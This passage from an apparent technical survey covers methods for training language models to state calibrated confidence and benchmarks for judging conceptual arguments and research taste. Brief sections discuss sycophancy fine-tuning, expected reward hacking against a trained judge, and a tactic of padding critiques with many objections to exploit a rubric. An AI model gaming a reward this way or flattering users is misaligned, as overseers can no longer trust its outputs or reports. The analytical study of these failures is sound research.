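| Plain reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Plain reward, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained with RLCR was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the plain reward and had a far lower calibration error. RLCR also did slightly better than training a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to estimate the answering model's confidence, an approach that roughly doubles the computation.

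On HotpotQA, ordinary training lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.53 to 0.37, again because accuracy rose. The remaining 0.37 equals the error rate, so this policy too expressed near-certainty in every answer. The paper reports that ordinary training harms calibration, which was true only on the other datasets.

ECE ignores resolution, so it helps to check AUROC too, the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. AUROC was 0.50 for the plain reward, no better than chance, and 0.69 for RLCR. However, the gain in resolution was modest. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, compared with about 0.235 for always stating 62% confidence.

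Training on maths gave similar results. RLCR's accuracy was 72.7% against 72.9%, and its ECE was 0.10 against 0.26. On other subjects, its accuracy was slightly lower this time, at 50.9% against 52.5%. A short warm-up on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty improved calibration further but cut accuracy on those subjects to 43.8%.

RLCR also has the policy analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence score, but most of the benefit came from the reward. Adding the analysis to the policy trained on the plain reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while removing it from the RLCR policy raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

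This success does not always repeat. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a run of 437 steps with a similar reward on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a likely reason, that the policy can learn only from confidence values it samples. If all eight responses to a question state 90%, right answers earn 0.99 and wrong ones −0.81, so training can favour the right answers but cannot reward lower confidence, because no response expressed it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that RLCR supplies the right incentive for calibration but does not guarantee it.

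### Following a confidence target

Some applications need a policy that answers only when it is 90% sure, while others need its best guess. Kalai and colleagues' penalties could in principle teach one policy to do both, if the prompt states the confidence target. An earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed because the policy behaved the same way at every target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

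As the previous section explained, when a group contains only two different rewards, this division removes the effect of the size of the gap between them. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at 90%, but both penalties lead to the same update in a group of only wrong answers and abstentions. The two targets differ only in the size of this penalty, which affects the update only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and these groups were rare.

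Their method, RLEC, drops the division. To keep the large penalties from dominating training, it also gradually shrinks the rewards for high targets, in a way that doesn't affect which questions are worth answering. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had clearly learned to respond to the target, but its accuracy still fell short of the strictest one. It did worst on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where its accuracy was an average of 38 percentage points below the target. When the researchers made the model answer every question, its accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 58.2% after training on the plain reward.

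RLCR and confidence targets turn out to be closely related. Suppose a policy with confidence $q$ answers at every target $t$ up to $q$ and abstains above it. Score a right answer $1-t$, a wrong one $-t$ and an abstention 0, which is Kalai and colleagues' scheme multiplied by $1-t$. Adding up over all targets gives

$$2\int_0^q (c-t)\,dt = 2qc-q^2 = c-(q-c)^2$$

because $c$ is 0 or 1. This is RLCR's reward. RLCR therefore trains for every target at once and leaves someone else to apply the threshold, while RLEC has the policy apply it. One practical difference is precision. The RLCR model that He, He and colleagues trained stated confidence only in steps of 10%, so no threshold could separate its answers more finely.

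### Rewarding agreement among samples

In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that a Llama model trained with RLCR often gave different confidence scores to responses with the same meaning. They therefore measure confidence by how strongly a policy's samples agree, and train the policy so that stronger agreement indicates an answer is more likely to be correct.

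Their method, CSR, gives a right answer a bonus equal to the share of the other samples that agree with it, and a wrong answer a bonus equal to the share that *disagree*. Suppose two of eight responses to the coat problem give the correct answer, £48, while five give £50 and one gives £52. Each £48 earns 1/7, or 0.14, each £50 earns 0.43, and the £52 earns 1. Unlike a majority-vote reward, this bonus does not reinforce a popular mistake. But it rewards a mistake most when no other sample shares it, and when the researchers trained on the bonus alone, accuracy fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 examples.

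CSR therefore adds the bonus to the reward for correctness, with a weight that rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. At first, the right answer, £48, gets a total reward of 1.11 and the wrong answer, £52, gets 0.80. At the final weight, £52 would get slightly more than £48, 1.20 against 1.17, so the schedule relies on right answers having become common by then.

Across three models, CSR's accuracy on four sets of questions stayed within 2 percentage points of the plain reward's. With CSR, Llama's average ECE was 0.11, compared with 0.19 for the plain reward and 0.16 for RLCR. Yu and colleagues also report that RLCR's confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than the untrained models' confidence did, the opposite of what Damani and colleagues found. The two comparisons use different baselines. Damani and colleagues used the untrained model's stated confidence, which was nearly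 useless, whereas Yu and colleagues used the agreement among 16 of its samples. Agreement is a stronger signal, but measuring it takes 16 responses instead of the one RLCR needs.

### Should a lucky answer earn less?

RLCR and CSR both reward a right answer even when the policy has low confidence in it. *Beyond Correctness* (He, Ren and colleagues, 2025) argues for penalising such answers. Small models often reach a right answer by luck after poor reasoning, and a reward for correctness alone reinforces the reasoning along with the answer. The paper's reward model, C2RM, learns to prefer right answers that at least half of a model's samples agree on. Its rejected examples include wrong answers and right answers that fewer samples reach. If the policy honestly states 30% confidence in a right answer, RLCR gives it a reward of 0.51, whereas C2RM's training data would count the response among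 the rejected examples.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy averaged 53.1% on four benchmarks after training with C2RM, up from 46.8% before training. It averaged 49.9% when trained with a plain answer reward and 48.6% with a reward model trained on correctness alone. C2RM's largest gains over the plain reward were on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (35.4% against 28.8%), and on logic problems (73.4% against 68.0%). The plain reward did slightly better on MATH-500.

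The reason for the gain is less certain. Each question has one right answer, which a given model produces either often or rarely. Every training pair that contrasts a confident right answer with a doubtful one must therefore compare two different models. The models included Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, so C2RM may have learned to prefer the stronger model's style of reasoning. The researchers suspect that a version trained on confidence alone had picked up on linguistic patterns. They report no calibration results in the main experiments, so it is unclear whether the policy learned to express its confidence more accurately.

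The proposal makes most sense when answers are easy to guess, as on a four-option question, where random guessing is right a quarter of the time. It makes less sense on an open maths problem, where a right answer that appears in three samples out of ten is rarely luck and may be the only example of sound reasoning the policy can learn from.

### Learning from a user's or a judge's opinion

Calibration barely changed when Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in the prompt, with a bonus for sounding certain. After 750 steps, the ECE of its option probabilities on 1,000 exam questions had risen from 0.097 to 0.103, which is well within the noise (p = 0.38), so the title overstates the result. Accuracy had fallen from 55.6% to 54.9%. The exam questions contained no planted answers, and Sahoo measured option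 probabilities rather than stated confidence, so the results don't rule out that the model becomes overconfident only when a user pushes it.

When there is no answer key, a model can learn to predict a judge's scores instead. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model writes a response and then predicts the scores from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4 will give the response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward combines the quality of the response with the accuracy of the predictions. A second phase trains the model on the judge's actual scores, adjusting only the part of its output that contains the predictions.

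With 160 training examples, agreement with the judge, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.70 to 0.75 on one benchmark and from about 0.5 to 0.61 on two others. Response quality stayed the same or improved slightly. The predictions also held up with judges not used in training. But the policy learns to predict what a judge will think, which can differ from the truth. If the judge likes the friendly explanation that the coat costs £50, a perfectly trained policy will predict a high mark for it.

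### Repairing calibration after training

Developers who have only the finished model can still correct its confidence. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute aligned models' overconfidence to preference collapse, in which training makes a policy favour the popular response more heavily than people do. The weak drift penalty in the previous section did this when it turned a 60% preference into 98%. Xiao and colleagues argue that this collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

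To fix this, they fine-tune the model on questions from the relevant subject with the correct answers. This lowered the ECE of several models from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07 while preserving or improving their performance. With heavier fine-tuning, accuracy keeps rising but overconfidence returns. To counter this, they add a term that groups the model's predictions by confidence and pulls each group's confidence towards its observed accuracy.

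They describe this as a threshold accuracy, below which a model can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy and above which there is a trade-off between the two. The threshold is by definition the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model can reach with current methods, so it will move as methods improve. It also matters less when developers adjust the model's probabilities after training instead of retraining it. For example, dividing all the logits by a constant greater than 1 lowers a model's confidence without changing which option comes first. Sahoo used a more flexible adjustment, fitted on 200 labelled questions. On the remaining questions, it cut the sycophantic model's ECE from 0.107 to 0.042 and raised its accuracy by 3 percentage points.

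Such adjustments apply to probabilities that a program reads from the model. They don't change a sentence like "I'm certain", so an assistant that talks to users would still need training to express the corrected probability.

### Better reasoning or better reporting?

Most of the evidence suggests that these rewards teach a policy to report uncertainty it could already detect. RLCR greatly improved calibration on HotpotQA without raising accuracy above the plain reward's. The Qwen model that kept stating confidence above 90% under an RLCR-style reward reached an ECE of 0.031 when it was instead trained to state the confidence that researchers had estimated from its internal activity. That activity already contained information that the model's stated confidence had not reflected. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) therefore argues against relying on written numbers and proposes a separate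 confidence output that training can adjust directly. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that their untrained model could already predict the judge's scores well above chance from a few examples.

A policy can be calibrated without examining its own reasoning. Suppose it answers the coat problem 100 times, giving £50 in 60 responses and the correct answer, £48, in 40. If it states 40% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reflects only how hard the question is. Its average reward under RLCR is 0.16. A policy that detected the faulty argument would state 0% confidence in £50 and 100% in £48, for an average reward of 0.40. If it also corrected its wrong answers, the average would rise to 1.

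RLCR therefore rewards a policy for noticing its mistakes, and even more for fixing them. So far, policies have only partly learned to do this. Damani and colleagues added up the confidence that their policy gave to different answers to the same question, only one of which could be right. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar questions, where the policy could still be highly confident in contradictory answers. Weighting each sampled answer by its stated confidence still gave higher accuracy than counting every vote equally, though it did not improve the reasoning in any individual answer.

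*RL-ARC* (2026) has the policy state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. This could distinguish a £48 reached by luck from one reached by sound reasoning, but only if something other than the answer key checks the reasoning. Without such a check, a policy that reaches £48 by a false rule will learn to be confident in that rule.

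## How can a reward model be judged where no answer can be checked?

Most of the rewards in the previous section relied on an answer key, but some subjects have none. Nobody can look up whether utilitarianism is true, or whether a strategy for governing advanced AI will work. A forecast about the 2060s will have an answer eventually, but too late to train on. Calibration is no easier to test on these subjects, because that requires checking how often claims given a certain probability turn out to be true.

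A developer can still compare a reward model's judgments with those of experts, test whether its judgments are consistent, or train it on related tasks that do have checkable answers. Comparison with experts has worked best so far, but it only measures how closely the model agrees with particular people, and experts in these subjects often disagree.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) calls such questions conceptual. These questions have no accessible true answer and no accepted method for finding one, but people can make progress on them by weighing arguments. Many subjects mix conceptual questions with ordinary ones. For example, a proof can settle whether a set of conditions on voting rules is consistent, but whether a good voting rule should meet those conditions is a conceptual question.

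Much of the work on AI risk has answers that nobody can check, so alignment researchers want models to be good at such work. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argue that once models match human experts at it, their output might far exceed what people produce unaided. A lot could then depend on whether models reach that level before they gain dangerous abilities. But current training needs plentiful and reliable feedback, so models tend to lag on tasks that nobody can verify.

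### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often accept that certain arguments are important. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob could object that in trolley cases our moral intuitions seem to depend on more than consequences, or that the theory breaks down when utilities are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the first objection is more central to the theory, and that the second is harder to dispute but becomes almost irrelevant if Alice has said she is only considering finite cases.

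Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), therefore contains ratings of single arguments. It now has 560 position texts, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings. The subjects include decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments, and others rated some of them independently. A short one takes about 5 to 15 minutes. Each rating has seven parts, on a scale from 0 to 1:

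- Centrality is how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness, in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this text, is the share of the critique's own statements that are true.
- Clarity is how well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.
- Dead weight is the share of the text that contributes nothing to the argument.
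- Single issue is whether the critique keeps to one point.
- The overall rating starts from strength times centrality, and the rater then adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors.

The product of strength and centrality measures how much of the position a critique refutes. Suppose that, according to a position, X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and either would establish Z, so Z has a 75% chance. Completely refuting X lowers this to 50%, a drop of one third, so an attack on X has a centrality of 1/3. A critique that only halves the probability of X has a strength of 0.5 and refutes one sixth of the position. Raters often can't tell whether a critique is strong but peripheral or central but weak, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the product.

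One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because that premise is only a claim about what someone believes, but Claude Opus 4, a strong model in 2025, gave it 0.9. A second critique opens with almost the same words but locates the "ought" in the other premise, since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. The raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. Both critiques conclude that the derivation fails, so a judge that looked only at conclusions could not tell them apart.

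### How far the raters agree

Cooper and colleagues tested the idea by having four to six people independently rate about 50 critiques and then discuss them for seven to eight hours. They measured the gap between two ratings as a weighted average over the seven parts, with half the weight on the overall rating. Before discussion, individual raters were between 0.081 and 0.127 away from the group's final average. Afterwards, they were between 0.058 and 0.069 away. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.169 away.

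The comparison slightly favors the humans, because the average includes their own ratings. But in one case the raters ended up largely agreeing on how strong a critique was despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was right, which is the kind of agreement the approach needs.

Most large disagreements between raters came from reading a position or critique differently, or from different views on how much detail a refutation needs. Three were still large at the end. One was over a critique of the position that poverty doesn't reduce freedom, because only interference by other people can. The critique was that it is odd to call someone born without legs free to walk, but not someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. How convincing a rater finds a thought experiment like this depends partly on what they already believe about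 freedom, so rating arguments reduces the influence of people's conclusions but doesn't remove it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the current LMCA score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy. If that noise is unrelated to an argument's true quality, a correlation of 0.85 means that about 72% of the variation in the experts' average ratings reflects quality and 28% is noise. Correlation also ignores scale, so a judge that halved all its ratings would get the same score. A high score therefore doesn't show that a judge's 0.9 means the same as an expert's 0.9.

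LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Another 20% comes from 407 decision theory questions with right answers, and the last 20% from ACCoRD, a test of coherence. In ACCoRD, separate copies of a model make related judgements, which are then checked for consistency. For example, the probability given for "A and B" should be no higher than the probability given for A. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. Cooper and colleagues report that the best models are still well below the ceiling on both LMCA and ACCoRD, and loosely expect LMCA scores to start levelling off around mid-2027.

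### A judge trained on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how the same team used the ratings to train a judge, starting from the open model Qwen 3.6-27B. The judge reads a position and a critique and answers with one digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first. Its rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Rating a critique takes only one pass through the model. Training needs only the experts' ratings, whereas teaching a model to reason by example would need a written chain of reasoning for every critique.

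Training on the average alone would let the judge express a rating of 0.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9. The researchers instead set a target for every digit, in the shape of a bell curve around the expert's rating $\mu$:

$$q_d\propto e^{-(d-\mu)^2/2s^2},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\sum_{d=0}^{9}q_d\log p_d$$

Here $p_d$ is the judge's probability for digit $d$, and $s$ is the width of the curve. Near misses then incur only a small penalty, which suits uncertain ratings. Because the researchers choose the width, the spread of the judge's probabilities does not measure how much experts disagree.

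The judge was tested on how well it ranked critiques of the same position. When it ranked a pair in the wrong order, the error was the difference between the expert's two ratings, so reversing 0.45 and 0.43 gave an error of 0.02, and reversing 0.9 and 0.1 gave an error of 0.8. In an earlier version of the dataset, random ratings had an average error of 0.173.

Training improved the judge on all five train-test splits and closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, which reasoned before rating. These runs lasted three epochs, which turned out to be too short. On one split, the error fell from 0.1106 before training to 0.0758 after three epochs and 0.0532 after twelve. The twelve-epoch result is a large gain from only 262 critiques, but it comes from a single split.

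Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. On one test split, the expert rated 58 model-written critiques at 0.1 or below. The untrained judge scored 29% of them at 0.9 or above, compared with 10% of equally bad critiques by people. The trained judge scored no critique in either group that high. It could have done this by avoiding high scores altogether, but that would not have improved its rankings.

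A more serious worry is that a judge could learn to recognise an author's style. Model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak, and long ones by the researchers are almost always strong, so a judge could do well by noticing who wrote each critique. To test this, the team had the critiques reworded and also translated into Mandarin. Rewording barely changed the trained judge's ratings, and it still did better than the untrained judge. In Mandarin, the trained judge's results were worse at first, and it did worse than the untrained one on two splits. After twelve epochs, its error on the split above was 0.0547, almost the same as in English.

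These tests rule out reliance on exact wording, but the judge could still rely on length, the number of points or the amount of detail, which a paraphrase mostly preserves and which differ between authors. Pairs like the two Aunt Dahlia critiques would be a better test, because they share a style and a conclusion and differ only in the reason. A developer could also measure the judge's accuracy separately on critiques by people and by models.

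No one has yet trained a policy against this judge. The team calls this the natural next step and expects reward hacking to be a major problem. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) later used LMCA, but only to test how well its trained models rate arguments.

A policy might exploit such a judge by listing every objection it can generate, in case one succeeds. Under the rubric, adding bad arguments to a good one shouldn't lower strength times centrality, even if nine tenths of the critique is wrong, so a policy rewarded for that product would learn this tactic. The overall rating is a safer reward because errors and padding lower it. A perfect refutation surrounded by padding might be rated only 0.5.

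### Seven ways of not seeking the truth

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* tries to avoid expert ratings where possible. It defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge its own beliefs through reasoning. Suppose someone in 1543 asks a model trained on church texts whether Copernicus is right. A truth-seeking model would judge the theory by how well it predicts what astronomers see. A model that answers no because the Pope does may be honest, but it isn't seeking the truth. A model that privately agrees with Copernicus but answers no to please a clergyman is dishonest.

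Nobody can score this directly on open questions, so the researchers listed seven failures and looked for a measure of each.

| Failure | Measure |
|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail | A language model judge that uses a debate |
| Avoiding offence at the expense of the evidence | The same judge |
| Repeating common wisdom | The same judge |
| Confirmation bias | The Martingale test |
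| Sycophancy within the reasoning | Whether a user's support for a wrong answer stops the model from raising considerations against it |
| Inconsistent beliefs | Mutual predictability, as in internal coherence maximisation |
| Claims too vague to test | Whether a response helps another model predict the results of web searches |

The last measure failed because different predictor models disagreed about which responses were useful, and its scores did not correlate with models' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The debate judge's scores correlated at 0.595 with human annotations after calibration on three labelled examples. The researchers don't know whether that correlation would hold if a model were trained against the judge.

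Mutual predictability correlated strongly with LMArena ratings, even after the researchers controlled for response length and style. The result shows only that models with more consistent answers are also more popular, although the researchers treat the ratings as a gold standard. Better models probably score higher on both, so the correlation is weak evidence that more consistent answers are more likely to be true on questions nobody can check.

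Training made no difference or made things worse in about half of the tests on a measure or subject other than the one trained on, and in none of them did it improve forecasting accuracy. It did help in two notable cases. Training for consistency on conceptual questions reduced confusion on them, and training for forecasting accuracy made forecasts more consistent. The researchers also compared system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives, and found no correlation between how much a prompt helped with forecasting and how much it helped with judging academic papers. These results are evidence against training judgement where answers exist and then relying on it where they don't.

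Three methods were useful for particular purposes:

- For consistency, the model answers a set of questions and then repeatedly answers each one again with its other answers as examples. This needs no labels and doesn't change the model's weights. It made the model less inclined to put acceptability before evidence.
- For coverage, the researchers listed the considerations in a human-written text and rewarded the model for the share it mentioned. The model lost nothing for adding considerations or reaching a different conclusion.
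- For forecasting, they used the Brier score as the reward. This improved both calibration and resolution, while imitating example forecasts made calibration worse.

Coverage training comes close to using human reasons as a list of points not to miss, the safe use suggested earlier. It brought very large improvements even on new subjects and other measures, which makes it the main exception to the weak transfer. Most of the gain came from the model learning to reason for much longer. The model got better at thinking of considerations but not obviously better at weighing them, which the reward does nothing to teach.

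Training a model for coverage first and then on the Brier score worked poorly, even though the two methods ought to complement each other, since the Brier reward teaches a model to turn considerations into a judgement. The researchers recommend choosing one method for each use. They report results only for training in that order, so mixing the two rewards from the start might still work, and they describe the study as preliminary.

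### Predicting which research proposals experts prefer

In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton released *TASTE*, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for empirical projects, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four reading each proposal. The researchers first scored proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

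Raw preferences were nearly useless as labels, because before discussion researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. After discussion, agreement with the two researchers in the other pair rose to 68% for judgements marked as strongly confident, but stayed around chance for the rest. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time.

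Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, matching 60% of the labels when it could reason for longer, up from 48%. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The 60% could also be luck, because if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would reach about 60% four or five times in ten.

Part of the problem is a bias that more knowledge of AI safety wouldn't fix. Researchers and models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models still did. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question. A score that far below chance suggests that the model based its choices on a real difference between the proposals but favored the wrong one.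 Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

A reader of the online post about *TASTE* objected to the conclusion that models do worse than human researchers, because the researchers had talked to each other and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be fairer to compare models with pairs of researchers after a discussion. The 77% also applies only to pairs of proposals chosen for a confident, clear preference, so it doesn't show how often a researcher can pick the better of two typical proposals.

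### Is expert agreement only coherence among experts?

Both benchmarks estimate how good human labels are from how well people agree. Earlier sections showed the weakness of this when a policy votes on its own answers, because shared mistakes agree with each other too. The objection is easy to put in numbers. Suppose two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability $q$, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

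$$P(\text{agree})=q^2+(1-q)^2$$

An agreement rate of 77% then gives $q\approx 0.87$. The labels would then be more accurate than the agreement rate suggests, and a perfect judge would match 87% of them. But agreement alone can't establish this, because $q\approx 0.13$ fits equally well. If mistakes are not independent, even $q=0.5$ is possible, since researchers who follow the same fashion can agree 77% of the time about a feature unrelated to quality.

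The raters' judgements may reflect shared fashions. *TASTE*'s ten researchers came from one research fellowship and one research centre. LMCA's raters were mostly collaborators on the project, and a judge trained on LMCA learns largely to predict Emery Cooper's ratings. Cooper and colleagues allow that other raters might have given different results.

Two findings in *TASTE* weaken the objection. Discussion raised agreement even between researchers who had not talked to each other, so the increase can't be due only to researchers persuading their partners. Also, 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 9% because someone didn't know of relevant earlier work. Correcting such mistakes should bring a judgement closer to the truth as well as to other people's judgements. This reasoning doesn't apply to the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations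 about how experiments would turn out, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

Many of LMCA's ratings can also be defended because they rest on points that anyone can check, such as which of Aunt Dahlia's premises contains a moral claim. And when raters with opposite conclusions agree about an argument, it can't be because they share a conclusion, though they could still share a taste for a certain kind of argument, such as the formal style common in decision theory.

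Expert agreement can also be too low a standard. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured research taste by results. A model chose experiments on eight AI research problems, a separate coding agent ran them, and the score was how much computing the model needed to match the best human expert's result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A test of agreement with those experts would have counted some of its better choices as errors. This is compatible with *TASTE*, which is largely about which problems are worth studying, because *TasteVal* gave the model its problems. But it means a low score on *TASTE* could reflect either bad judgement or good judgement that differs from the experts', and only results could show which.

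Researchers could obtain some of those results. They could carry out a random sample of *TASTE*'s proposals and see whether they learned more from the preferred ones. For long-range forecasting, they could have a judge who doesn't know the outcomes rate old arguments about questions that have since been settled. Philosophy has no such test, so the best available check is to recruit raters who reject each other's conclusions and give the most weight to the ratings on which they still agree.
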